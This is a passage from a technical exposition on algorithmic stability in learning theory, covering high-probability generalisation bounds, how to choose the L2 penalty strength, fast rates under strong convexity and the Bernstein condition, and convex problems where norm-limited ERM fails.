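A bound on the mean square still gives a poor dependence on δ. Through Chebyshev's inequality, it limits the gap to √((16γ² + 2/n)/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For very small δ, Feldman and Vondrák therefore proved a second bound,

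gap ≤ 8√((2γ + 1/n) ln(8/δ)).

The proof uses many hypothetical, independent training runs and a randomised procedure that selects one with close to the largest gap between test and training loss. The procedure comes from differential privacy and is stable, so even the selected run has a small expected gap. Since the largest of many gaps is small on average, a large gap in any one run must be rare.

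With γ = 1/√n this bound falls as n^(−1/4), which is slower than the 1/√n of sampling error. In 2019, Feldman and Vondrák closed most of the difference by showing that, for some constant c,

gap ≤ c[γ log(n) log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n)].

The proof uses two ideas. One is to bound the gap on n examples by the gap on a smaller set of n′ examples. This step alone replaces γ√n + 1/√n with γ√n′ + 1/√n′, and choosing n′ = 1/γ gives 2√γ, the same rate as in 2018. The other is to subtract the mean of the loss at each point and clamp the result to a narrow range, which adds little error because the algorithm is stable. The proof repeats these two steps for about log n rounds, which produces the factor of log n in the bound.

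### Removing the last factor of log n

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms*, reduced the problem to bounding the sum of the gᵢ alone. They bounded its moments, which are expectations of powers. For a random quantity X, let ‖X‖ₚ be the p-th root of E|X|ᵖ. Applying Markov's inequality to |X|ᵖ shows that |X| exceeds e‖X‖ₚ with probability at most e^(−p), which equals δ when p = ln(1/δ). So if ‖X‖ₚ grows in proportion to p, the bound on |X| grows in proportion to ln(1/δ).

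Their inequality leads to

‖gap‖ₚ ≤ 2γ + 24√2 · pγ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 4√(p/n) for p ≥ 2.

The proof divides the examples into nested blocks, each half the size of the one before, and adds up one contribution from each of the about log₂ n levels. The authors also constructed functions with the three properties of the gᵢ whose sum has moments of the same order as the bound, apart from the logarithm. They asked whether the logarithm could be removed.

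In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, answered yes. They proved that

‖gap‖ₚ ≤ 33pγ + √(2p/n) for p ≥ 2,

so that with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most a constant times γ ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n).

They begin by splitting each gᵢ into its mean given zᵢ and a remainder. The means are independent of one another and produce the sampling term. The remainders are harder because they depend on all the examples at once, and the proof first treats the case where every example is a fair random sign εᵢ. Controlling the moments then comes down to showing that the expectation of the product

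∏(1 + εᵢaᵢ(ε))

stays below a constant for every n. Here each aᵢ is a small number that does not depend on εᵢ and depends only slightly on each of the other signs.

The proof treats this expectation as the average number of patterns of n signs that a random map sends to themselves. To choose where a pattern x goes, the map tosses n biased coins, and the i-th comes up +1 with probability (1 + aᵢ(x))/2. The probability that x maps to itself is therefore the product of (1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2 over all i, and adding these probabilities over all 2ⁿ patterns gives the expectation above. If the aᵢ were constants, and the map used the same random numbers for every starting pattern, all patterns would have the same destination and exactly one would map to itself. The true aᵢ vary only slightly between patterns, so two patterns are unlikely to both map to themselves, and the average count remains bounded however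 large n is.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen extend the result for signs to arbitrary examples by drawing a second training set, pairing its examples with those of the first, and tossing a fair coin to choose one from each pair. Once the pairs are fixed, only the coin tosses are random, so the result for signs applies.

In November the same two researchers gave a different proof in *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026), bounding the p-th moment of the gap by 31pγ + 4√(p/n). They reconstruct the sum of the remainders from the effects of replacing examples in pairs, instead of adding up levels of blocks. They control all the pairs with a single operator, which satisfies a strong bound for mean squares and a weaker one for mean absolute values. Interpolating between these two bounds introduces a factor proportional to p, but no factor that depends on n.

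The November paper also replaces the worst-case range of the loss in the sampling term with its variance. If V is the variance of the learned model's loss on a fresh example, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

84γ ln(e²/δ) + 2√(V ln(e²/δ)/n) + 4 ln(e²/δ)/n.

For a loss between 0 and 1, V is at most the test loss. A model with a very low test loss therefore has less sampling error, and if both γ and the test loss are of order 1/n, the whole bound is too.

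### Why the factor ln(1/δ) has to stay

With the logarithm of n removed, the remaining question was whether the stability term needs its factor of ln(1/δ), which the expected gap does not have. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, had constructed stable learners whose gap is of order γ + 1/√n, but only with constant probability, so their result did not cover rare failures.

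The signed loss suggests that the factor is necessary. With fair signs the gap is z̄²/λ, which equals γT²/2, where T = √n · z̄ is close to a standard normal variable. For small δ, T² exceeds a level proportional to ln(1/δ) with probability δ, so the gap reaches the order of γ ln(1/δ) with that probability. But this example uses the loss −zw, which has no fixed range. If we instead use the loss ½ − zw and keep w between −½ and ½, the loss lies between 0 and 1. Once z̄/λ passes ½, the weight stops growing and the gap is only |z̄|/2, which is ordinary sampling error.

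*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) explains why this failure is not specific to one choice of range. In a construction of this type, the limit on the loss takes effect when ln(1/δ) reaches about 1/(γ²n), which is also where γ ln(1/δ) would begin to exceed the sampling term. Clipping therefore removes exactly the part of the gap that the example was meant to show.

Dewasurendra's solution, published in August 2026, uses very many features instead of one. Each example has a long list of fair random signs. For each position in the list, the learner adds up the signs over the training set and ignores the position unless the sum is close to a high threshold of about n/4. Beyond that point, the weight on the position rises by γ/2 for each unit of the sum, up to a cap proportional to γp. Replacing an example changes a sum by at most 2, so no weight changes by more than γ.

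Any one position almost never reaches the threshold, but the list is so long that exactly one position reaches it with probability at least 6e^(−p/2). When that happens, at least five-eighths of the training examples have +1 in that position, compared with half of the population. The learner gives the position a weight proportional to γp even though the excess of +1s is due to chance, which lowers its training loss and leaves its test loss unchanged. The learner predicts with the largest of the weighted signs instead of their sum, so the length of the list affects neither the stability nor the range of the loss.

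By including several groups of positions with different caps, along with a term for sampling error, Dewasurendra obtained one learner that covers all confidence levels. For some constants c and c′, and every p from 1 to cn, its gap is at least

c′ · min{1, γp + √(p/n)}

with probability at least e^(−p). With p = ln(1/δ), this matches the upper bound from the same month except for the constants. In November, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved a similar lower bound with the explicit constant 1/256, valid for every n and every p ≥ 1.

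These results settle what anyone can conclude from γ and the range of the loss alone. They do not show that regularised ERM has gaps this large, because Dewasurendra's learner does not minimise a penalised loss and its number of features grows exponentially with n. As Dewasurendra notes, convexity or a fixed low dimension may allow smaller gaps, but a proof would have to use that structure and not just γ.

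### What the bounds certify in practice

Take L = 1, a loss between 0 and 1, and a failure probability of δ = 0.01. Let λ = 2/√n, so that γ = 2/(λn) = 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, λ is 0.02 and γ is 0.01, and the 2002 bound is

0.01 + 201 × √(4.605/20,000) ≈ 3.06.

The loss never exceeds 1, so the gap cannot either, which makes this bound uninformative. More data does not help, because the bound approaches 2√(ln(100)/2), or about 3.03, as n grows.

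For the August 2026 bound, Markov's inequality with p = ln(100) ≈ 4.605 gives

e × (33 × 4.605 × 0.01 + √(2 × 4.605/10,000)) ≈ 4.21.

At this sample size, the new bound is worse than the old one. But it shrinks as 1/√n, and it falls below 1 at about 178,000 examples. (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's published version replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(e²/δ) so that it holds for every δ. It gives 6.02 at 10,000 examples and falls below 1 at about 363,000.)

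| Bound, with λ = 2/√n and δ = 0.01 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Falls below 1 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | 3.06 | 3.04 | never |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018, logarithmic in 1/δ | 2.93 | 0.93 | about 733,000 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018, mean square with Chebyshev | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1,800 |
| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2020 | 60 | 8.5 | more than 130 million |
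| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026 | 4.21 | 0.42 | about 178,000 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November 2026 | 4.11 | 0.41 | about 169,000 |

The 2019 bound is missing from the table because its constant is unspecified.

At a failure probability of δ = 1%, the mean-square bound from 2018 is the tightest in the table, even though it grows fastest as δ shrinks. Its constants are small, and its factor of 1/√δ = 10 is much smaller than the constant 33 multiplied by e and by ln(100). The November 2026 bound is tighter only when δ is below about 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 runs. Such a small δ makes sense for someone who trains thousands of models and needs the guarantee to hold for all of them at once.

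The choice of λ also affects which bound is best. With λ = 1 and 10,000 examples, γ is only 0.0002, so the 2002 bound is 0.076 and the August 2026 bound is 0.165. The 2002 bound therefore remains useful for heavily regularised models, provided they still fit the data well enough.

The numbers in the table are large mostly because of constants. Without its constants, the 2026 formula γ ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) gives about 0.07 at 10,000 examples. The true gap can be even smaller. For the bounded loss ½ − zw with fair signs, which meets every assumption of the theorems, it is below about 0.013 in 99% of runs. The proven upper and lower constants differ by a factor of several thousand, so we know how the worst-case gap scales with γ, n and δ, but not how large it is.

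A held-out set gives a much better numerical guarantee about one trained model than a stability bound does. If the learner holds out 1,000 examples from training, Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least 99%, the test loss exceeds the average loss on those examples by at most 0.048. The best stability bound in the table would require more than 700,000 training examples to guarantee a gap that small.

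## How strong should the penalty be to balance fit against stability?

A stable learner can still have a high test loss, because test loss is the sum of training loss and the gap:

E[F(ŵ)] = E[Fₛ(ŵ)] + E[F(ŵ) − Fₛ(ŵ)].

The stability bound 2L²/(λn) limits the expected gap between test and training loss. The bound falls as λ grows, but a larger λ also raises the training loss. A good λ keeps the sum of the bound and the training loss small.

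### What a stronger penalty does to the fit

Take one training set and two strengths λ₁ < λ₂, with minimisers w₁ and w₂. Each minimiser does at least as well as the other on its own objective:

Fₛ(w₁) + (λ₁/2)‖w₁‖² ≤ Fₛ(w₂) + (λ₁/2)‖w₂‖²

Fₛ(w₂) + (λ₂/2)‖w₂‖² ≤ Fₛ(w₁) + (λ₂/2)‖w₁‖².

Adding the inequalities cancels the training losses and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)‖w₂‖² ≤ (λ₂ − λ₁)‖w₁‖², so ‖w₂‖ ≤ ‖w₁‖. The top inequality then gives Fₛ(w₁) ≤ Fₛ(w₂). On any training set, therefore, a stronger penalty never lengthens the weight vector or lowers the training loss, even if the loss is not convex.

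A very large λ forces the weights toward zero, since ‖ŵ‖ is at most L/λ. An SVM with zero weights is perfectly stable and has no gap between training and test loss, because its hinge loss is 1 on every example. But it also gives every input a score of 0, so it is useless for classification.

The generalisation gap can grow as λ increases, even though the bound on it steadily falls. Suppose the loss is a·max{0, 1 − w}, where a is 1 or 2 with equal probability. For any positive λ up to 1, every training set gives w = 1, where the loss is zero, so there is no gap. At λ = 2 the minimiser is half the sample mean of a, because the stronger penalty pulls it away from the corner of the loss at w = 1. The minimiser then varies with the sample, and the expected gap is 1/(8n).

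### The strength that minimises the bound

Let w* be any fixed weight vector of norm at most B, such as the one with the lowest test loss. Because ŵ minimises the regularised objective,

Fₛ(ŵ) ≤ Fₛ(ŵ) + (λ/2)‖ŵ‖² ≤ Fₛ(w*) + (λ/2)‖w*‖².

The choice of w* does not depend on the sample, so the expected training loss of w* equals its test loss. Taking expectations therefore gives E[Fₛ(ŵ)] ≤ F(w*) + λB²/2. Adding the bound on the gap gives

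E[F(ŵ)] − F(w*) ≤ λB²/2 + 2L²/(λn).

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a bound of this kind an oracle inequality, because it compares the learner with a w* that only someone who knew the distribution could pick. The right side is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at

λ = 2L/(B√n),

and the bound on expected excess risk is then 2LB/√n. With n = 10,000 and L = B = 1, the two terms are as follows.

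| λ | Cost in fit, λB²/2 | Bound on the gap, 2L²/(λn) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.0001 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |

Zero weights have an excess risk of at most LB = 1 without any training, so the top and bottom rows guarantee no improvement over them. The total changes slowly around the optimum, and any λ between 0.01 and 0.04 keeps it at or below 0.025.

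With a hundred times as much data, λ should be one tenth as large, and the guarantee also falls to a tenth. In SVM software that uses C = 1/(λn), the rule becomes C = B/(2L√n), which is 0.005 for 10,000 examples and 0.0005 for a million when L = B = 1. Rescaling the features changes L and B in opposite directions. This changes the best λ but not the guarantee, which depends on L and B only through their product.

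One can also choose λ from a target excess risk ε. In *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026) set λ = ε/B², so that the penalty contributes at most ε/2. The expected gap is at most the remaining ε/2 if n is at least 4L²B²/ε². A target of 0.02 again gives λ = 0.02 and 10,000 examples, and halving the target requires four times the data.

### The textbook's constant

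For the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David choose a slightly larger λ, 2√2·L/(B√n), with a guarantee of 2√2·LB/√n. Both are about 0.028 in the example above. Their λ is larger because their one-sided stability proof bounds the gap by 4L²/(λn). With the sharp bound, their λ gives a total of 0.0212, only 6% above the minimum.

Their choice is in fact the best one under a more careful bound on the fit. The derivation above ignored the strong convexity of the regularised objective, which makes w* worse than ŵ on that objective by at least (λ/2)‖w* − ŵ‖². Including this term gives

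Fₛ(ŵ) − Fₛ(w*) ≤ (λ/2)(‖w*‖² − ‖ŵ‖² − ‖w* − ŵ‖²) ≤ λB²/4.

The last step holds because ŵ and w* − ŵ add up to w*, so their squared lengths sum to at least ‖w*‖²/2. This halves the table's bound on the increase in training loss. The new total, λB²/4 + 2L²/(λn), is smallest at the textbook's λ, where it equals √2·LB/√n, or 0.0141 in the example. The λB²/4 bound can't be improved in general. If every example has the loss −(λB/2)w, the regularised minimiser is B/2, and its training loss exceeds that of w* = B by exactly λB²/4.

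### The cost of misjudging B

The formula for λ needs B, the norm of good weights, which the learner rarely knows. Suppose the learner uses cB in place of B. The cost in fit becomes LB/(c√n) and the bound on the gap becomes cLB/√n, so the guarantee is

(c + 1/c)·LB/√n.

A guess off by a factor of two in either direction weakens the guarantee by 25%. A factor of ten weakens it about fivefold, as the rows next to the optimum in the table show, and a factor of 100 weakens it fiftyfold. If the guess is too high, the penalty is too weak and the gap dominates the bound, while if it is too low, the fit dominates.

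λ can also be chosen without B. Setting λ = 2L/√n gives a bound of (‖w*‖² + 1)L/√n on excess risk relative to a comparison vector w*. This holds for every w* at once, so the learner does not have to choose a norm in advance, but the bound's dependence on the norm is worse. For weights of norm 10, the guarantee is 101L/√n instead of 20L/√n, and for weights of norm 0.1 it is 1.01L/√n instead of 0.2L/√n. *Fast Rates for Regularized Objectives* (Sridharan, Srebro and Shalev-Shwartz, 2008) proved a version of this result that holds with high probability for linear predictors. A norm of 1 is special under this rule, and changing the units of the features changes which weights have that norm. In practice, people usually tune λ on held-out data instead.

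### A guarantee for one training run

These guarantees are averages over training sets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. They choose λ = 4L/(B√(δn)) and search only among weights of norm at most B. They show that the excess risk is then at most

(4LB/√(δn))·(1 + 8/(δn)).

For n = 10,000, L = B = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives λ = 0.4 and an excess risk of at most 0.432. This penalty is twenty times as strong as the one that minimised the bound on the average excess risk.

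The reason for the stronger penalty is the way the proof uses Markov's inequality. Write F_λ(w) = F(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² for the regularised test loss, and w_λ for its minimiser. The regularised training objective is no higher at ŵ than at w_λ, and its expected value at w_λ is F_λ(w_λ). It follows that

E[F_λ(ŵ)] − F_λ(w_λ) ≤ expected gap ≤ 2L²/(λn).

F_λ(ŵ) − F_λ(w_λ) is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it is at most 2L²/(δλn) with probability at least 1 − δ. The term for the reduction in fit, λB²/2, is the same for every sample, so it isn't divided by δ. Balancing the two terms gives λ = 2L/(B√(δn)) and a guarantee of 2LB/√(δn). Both equal 0.2 in the example. The published constants are about twice as large because the original proof uses the one-sided stability bound and counts the penalty as part of the loss.

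Minimising this bound at higher confidence therefore requires a stronger penalty. The bound still depends heavily on δ, and a failure probability of one in a million would multiply it by 1,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suspected that ln(1/δ) could replace 1/δ in their bound for strongly convex losses.

### When the loss is already strongly convex

The penalty supplies curvature, and a loss that already has enough curvature does not need it. Suppose every example's loss is μ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz over the permitted weights. With λ = 0, the stability proof works with μ in place of λ, and no penalty pulls the solution away from the best weights. The expected excess risk is then at most

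2L²/(μn),

the constant that Avetisyan and colleagues also obtain. With L = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.002, compared with 0.02 for the best penalty on a loss that is merely convex. The advantage grows with n because the curvature stays at μ, whereas a penalty has to weaken as data accumulate.

If the loss has only a little curvature, adding a penalty can still improve the guarantee. The total becomes

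λB²/2 + 2L²/((λ + μ)n).

The bound is smallest when the penalty λ and the loss's own curvature μ add up to 2L/(B√n), or at λ = 0 if μ is already larger than that. For n = 10,000, L = B = 1 and μ = 0.005, the penalty that minimises the bound is 0.015. The total curvature needed falls as n grows, and with 160,000 or more examples this loss has enough curvature without a penalty.

Linear prediction rarely meets this assumption. As Sridharan and colleagues point out, the loss on a single example depends on the weights only through ⟨w, x⟩, so it is flat in every direction orthogonal to x. The average loss over the distribution can still be strongly convex if the features vary in every direction. Its curvature is then at least the loss's curvature in ⟨w, x⟩ times the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix. But the eigenvalues sum to at most κ², so with d features the smallest is at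 most κ²/d, or 0.001 with 1,000 features and κ = 1. In high dimensions, most of the guaranteed curvature must therefore come from the penalty.

### The regularised objective converges faster than the loss

With a penalty of fixed strength, the regularised objective is strongly convex whatever the data, and F_λ(ŵ) approaches its minimum at the rate 1/(λn). Sridharan and colleagues proved this with high probability for linear predictors with a convex Lipschitz loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

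F_λ(ŵ) − F_λ(w_λ) ≤ 8L²(32 + ln(1/δ))/(λn).

The test loss, measured without the penalty, converges more slowly than the regularised objective. With the signed loss −zw and signs of mean m, ŵ = z̄/λ and w_λ = m/λ. The regularised objective at ŵ exceeds its minimum by (z̄ − m)²/(2λ), while the test loss differs from its value at w_λ by −m(z̄ − m)/λ. With m = 0.5, λ = 1 and n = 10,000, the excess in the objective averages 0.0000375, but the test loss is typically off by 0.0043. The error in the weights is of order 1/√n. It changes the objective only by order 1/n, because the objective is flat at its minimum, but it changes the test loss by order 1/√n, because the test loss has a slope there.

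Sridharan and colleagues saw the same difference when they trained an SVM on simulated data. Each example had 300 features drawn uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5. Its label was the sign of the first feature if that feature's absolute value exceeded 1, and random otherwise. With λ fixed at 0.8 and training sets of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the excess regularised objective fell at about 1/n and the excess expected loss at about 1/√n.

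The constant in their bound is large, about 293 at δ = 0.01, compared with 2 in the bound on the average. With the penalty rebalanced for 10,000 examples and L = B = 1, their bound guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.24 at this δ, slightly worse than the 0.2 from Markov's inequality. Their bound is tighter when δ is below about 0.7%. At δ = 10⁻⁶, it gives 0.27, while Markov's inequality gives 20.

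### The Bernstein condition

The proof by Sridharan and colleagues depends on linear prediction. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) uses stability to cover every strongly convex Lipschitz loss.

A bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss cannot give a rate of 1/n, because the gap includes a sampling error of about 1/√n even for a rule that always returns the same weights. Excess risk compares two weight vectors, and a sample of unusually easy examples lowers the training loss of both. If the vectors have nearly the same loss on each example, most of this sampling error cancels when one training loss is subtracted from the other.

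The Bernstein condition says when that happens. It requires a constant b such that, for every permitted w,

E[(ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w*, z))²] ≤ b·[F(w) − F(w*)],

where w* has the lowest test loss. In plain words, weights that are almost as good as the best on average must also have almost the same loss as the best on individual examples.

To see how this produces a fast rate, let r be the excess risk of an empirical risk minimiser ŵ. Its training loss is no higher than that of w*, so r is at most

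[F(ŵ) − F(w*)] − [Fₛ(ŵ) − Fₛ(w*)].

This is the sampling error in the average difference between two losses. If ŵ did not depend on the sample, the Bernstein condition would bound the error's typical size by √(br/n), which shrinks with the excess risk r. If r is at most √(br/n), then it is at most b/n, so the rate improves from 1/√n to 1/n. Because ŵ does depend on the sample, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy use uniform stability to control the effect of that dependence. This adds a term of order γ log n.

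For a μ-strongly convex, L-Lipschitz loss, the condition follows in two steps. The squared difference in loss is at most L²‖w − w*‖², and strong convexity bounds ‖w − w*‖² by (2/μ)[F(w) − F(w*)]. So b = 2L²/μ, and b/n is the same as the bound on γ. Their result is that with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk is at most a constant times

(L²/(μn))·log(n)·ln(1/δ).

The signed loss, which is convex but has no curvature, violates the condition. The weights 1 and −1 have test losses −m and m, which differ by 2m, but their losses on every example differ by 2. So b must be at least 2/m, which grows without limit as m approaches zero.

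In *Algorithmic Stability I*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the factor log(n), leaving a constant times L² ln(1/δ)/(μn). Their result does not require a smooth loss or depend on the number of weights. It also covers a training loss with several minimisers, provided that this loss rises at least quadratically with distance from the set of minimisers. The result confirms what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had suspected about the dependence on δ. The table compares the factors that multiply L²/(μn) for 10,000 examples, omitting absolute constants.

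| Result for strongly convex losses | Factor | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | 1/δ | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy | log(n)·ln(1/δ) | 42 | 127 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | ln(1/δ) | 4.6 | 13.8 |

### How accurately to solve the problem

In practice, solvers stop short of the exact minimum. If the training objective is μ-strongly convex and the solver brings it within ε of its minimum, the weights are within √(2ε/μ) of the minimiser, so the test loss rises by at most L√(2ε/μ). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen show that their bound grows by only this amount, whereas Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy's result multiplies it by log(n) and ln(1/δ).

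The square root makes this requirement strict. With L = 1 and a penalty of 0.02 as the only curvature, keeping the solver's contribution at or below 0.005 requires ε to be at most 0.00000025. For linear prediction, the theorem of Sridharan and colleagues allows a much larger error. In one version of their bound, an optimisation error of ε adds only 2ε to the excess in the regularised objective, so an ε of 0.0025 would add 0.005.

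The type of loss also affects how long it takes to reach a given accuracy. In Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy's analysis of strongly convex Lipschitz losses, projected gradient descent takes on the order of n² steps to obtain the fast rate when the loss has corners. If the loss is smooth, on the order of log n steps are enough.

### Why a merely convex problem stays at 1/√n

Adding an L2 penalty makes any convex loss strongly convex, but the resulting 1/n rate applies to the regularised objective, whose minimiser is w_λ rather than w*. A bound on the original loss must also include the loss in fit caused by the penalty, which is up to λB²/2 in the simple bound. If λ is fixed, this term does not shrink as n grows. If λ is proportional to 1/n, it does shrink, but the stability term L²/(λn) stays constant. If λ is proportional to n^(−a), the two terms scale as n^(−a) and n^(a−1), so their sum shrinks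 fastest at a = 1/2, where both scale as n^(−1/2).

The fast rates are still useful for problems that are convex but not strongly convex, because they improve the guarantee for a single run by replacing the factor 1/√δ from Markov's inequality with √ln(1/δ). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's bound for the regularised objective gives a best λ of order (L/B)√(ln(1/δ)/n) and an excess risk at most of order LB√(ln(1/δ)/n).

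Sridharan and colleagues also show that the usual alternative to a fast rate for the objective gives a rate of only n^(−1/3). That alternative bounds the difference between training and test loss for all weights of norm up to √(2/λ) at once. An SVM's solution always lies in that range, since zero weights have a hinge loss of 1 and the penalty on ŵ cannot exceed 1. This gives an error of order κ/√(λn), and balancing it against the penalty leads to the n^(−1/3) rate. Ignoring constants, that is 0.046 for 10,000 examples, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n.

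No choice of λ improves on the 1/√n rate for every convex Lipschitz loss, and neither does any other learning method that returns weights of norm at most B. The earlier signed loss shows this, with a single weight between −B and B and signs whose mean is either m or −m, where m = 1/(2√n). With 10,000 examples, the expected number of +1s is 5,025 in the first case and 4,975 in the second, but the standard deviation is 50, so a sample gives little evidence about which case holds. The best weight is B in the first case and −B in the second. A fixed weight w has an excess risk of m(B − w) in the first case and m(B + w) in the second, which average to mB. Choosing w from the sample can reduce this average by at most about half, because the total variation distance between the two sample distributions is at most about m√n = 1/2. The expected excess risk is therefore at least about B/(4√n) in at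 least one of the cases, or LB/(4√n) for a loss with slope L. The guarantee of √2·LB/√n is less than six times this lower bound.

In *Empirical Risk Minimization for Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Zhang, Yang and Jin (2017) cite 1/√n as the optimal rate of stochastic gradient descent for convex Lipschitz losses and 1/(μn) for μ-strongly convex ones. Avetisyan and colleagues caution that such lower bounds often apply only to methods that see one gradient per example. The signed loss avoids that limitation because each sign reveals the example's whole loss function.

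### Faster rates when the best loss is small

The lower bound relies on labels that even the best weights cannot predict. If some weights achieve a test loss near zero and the loss is smooth, a much weaker penalty can give a rate of 1/n without strong convexity. For a non-negative, convex, β-smooth loss and λ of at least 4β/n, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that

E[F(ŵ)] ≤ (1 + 96β/(λn))·(F(w*) + λB²/2).

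When F(w*) = 0, setting λ = 4β/n makes the bound 50βB²/n. With β = B = 1 and 10,000 examples, the penalty is 0.0004 and the test loss is at most 0.005. If F(w*) is positive, the same λ is a poor choice because the bound multiplies F(w*) by 25. For noisier problems, the best λ under this bound is proportional to √(βF(w*)/n)/B, so the penalty should be stronger when the best weights predict less well.

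Small losses also help without a penalty. Zhang and colleagues show that, up to logarithms and fixed constants, the excess risk of ERM with d weights is of order d/n + √(F(w*)/n) when the loss is convex, smooth and non-negative and the expected loss is Lipschitz. If the expected loss is also μ-strongly convex and n is large compared with dβ/μ, the order improves to 1/(μn²) + βF(w*)/(μn). The rate can then reach 1/n², but only if F(w*) is at most of order 1/n.

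## Does a convex problem need the penalty at all?

Linear prediction does not need the penalty, because minimising the training loss over weight vectors of norm at most B gives nearly the same guarantee as penalising the norm. For some other convex Lipschitz losses, the penalty works but a norm limit fails, however many examples there are.

### Linear predictors with a norm limit

Take the loss −⟨w, z⟩, where each example z is a vector of norm at most κ. Let z̄ be the average of the training examples and m the expected example. The gap between test and training loss at any w is

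F(w) − Fₛ(w) = ⟨w, z̄ − m⟩.

Over all weights of norm at most B, the largest gap between training and test loss is B‖z̄ − m‖. The mean square of ‖z̄ − m‖ is at most κ²/n, so the largest gap is at most Bκ/√n on average, in any number of dimensions. With enough data, the two losses are therefore close for every permitted weight vector at once, a property called uniform convergence.

Hinge and logistic loss apply a fixed function to the score, and a standard argument extends the result to them in two steps. The first step replaces the test loss with the average loss on a second sample and randomly swaps examples between the two samples, which introduces a factor of 2. The second uses the fact that applying a function with slope at most 1 to the scores does not increase the resulting average. For a loss that is L-Lipschitz in the weights because of a bound on the features, the largest gap is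 then at most 2LB/√n on average. Avetisyan and colleagues give a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, in which the largest deviation is of order LB√(ln(2/δ)/n).

Plain ERM within the ball therefore has an expected excess risk of at most 2LB/√n, because its training loss is no higher than that of the best weights and its gap is no larger than the largest gap. With n = 10,000 and L = B = 1, the bound is 0.02, compared with 0.0141 for the best penalty. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) points out that counting free parameters would not give a dimension-free rate like this one. The bound has to use the size of the ball instead.

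### Limiting the norm and penalising it

On a single training set, the two methods are closely related. A penalised solution ŵ has the lowest training loss of all weight vectors no longer than itself, because any such vector with a lower loss would also have a lower penalised objective. So ŵ also solves the problem with norm limit ‖ŵ‖. Conversely, as Avetisyan and colleagues note, convex duality usually gives a penalty strength that matches a given norm limit. But the match depends on the data, so a fixed λ corresponds to different norm limits on different training sets.

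A norm limit also adds no curvature. Suppose the loss is again the signed loss −zw, with the weight kept between −B and B. If 5,001 of 10,001 examples are +1, the training loss is lowest at w = B. Changing one +1 to −1 moves the minimiser to −B, whereas a penalty would have limited the movement to 2/(λn). The rule with the norm limit is therefore as unstable as possible in the worst case, but its expected gap is still small. With fair signs, the expected gap is about 0.8B/√n, or 0.008 for B = 1 and 10,000 examples, because the minimiser jumps only when B and −B have nearly the same training loss.

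Underestimating B does less harm with a penalty than with a norm limit. Halving B in the formula for λ raises the bound on excess risk by only 25%, from 0.0141 to 0.0177 with 10,000 examples, but halving the norm limit can exclude all the good weights. If every example has the loss −w and the best weight within the original limit is 1, a limit of 1/2 leaves an excess risk of 1/2 at any sample size.

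### A loss with hidden coordinates

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues constructed a convex problem in which plain ERM fails despite a norm limit. The learner has to locate the centre of a distribution of points, but each example reveals only some of a point's coordinates. An example consists of a point c and a mask a, whose entries aⱼ are 1 for visible coordinates and 0 for hidden ones. The loss is the distance from w to c over the visible coordinates:

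ℓ(w, (c, a)) = √(Σ aⱼ(wⱼ − cⱼ)²).

This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz, and the weights have norm at most 1. Suppose c is always zero and each coordinate is visible in each example independently with probability 1/2. Then zero weights have a loss of 0 on every example.

A given coordinate is hidden in all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If there are more than 2ⁿ coordinates, at least one is hidden in all n examples with probability above 0.63. Let j be such a coordinate, and take the weight vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The error at position j is hidden in every training example, so the vector's training loss is 0, the lowest possible. Coordinate j is visible in a new example with probability 1/2, so the vector's test loss is 1/2.

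This takes just over a million coordinates with 20 training examples. If there are infinitely many coordinates, at least one almost surely stays hidden however large the sample is, so more data does not help.

Linear predictors avoid this problem because their feature vectors have bounded norm. If κ = 1 and there are d features, the mean squares of the features add up to at most 1, so they average at most 1/d. A feature that never appears in training may well appear in a fresh example, but in high dimensions most features are too small to change the score much. In the hidden-coordinate loss, by contrast, any one of a million coordinates can change the loss by 1, even though the loss is 1-Lipschitz.

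### A unique minimiser that fails

In this example, zero weights also minimise the training loss, so a learner that broke ties in favour of short vectors would succeed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues removed that option by adding a small term to the loss:

0.01 · Σ 2⁻ʲ(wⱼ − 1)².

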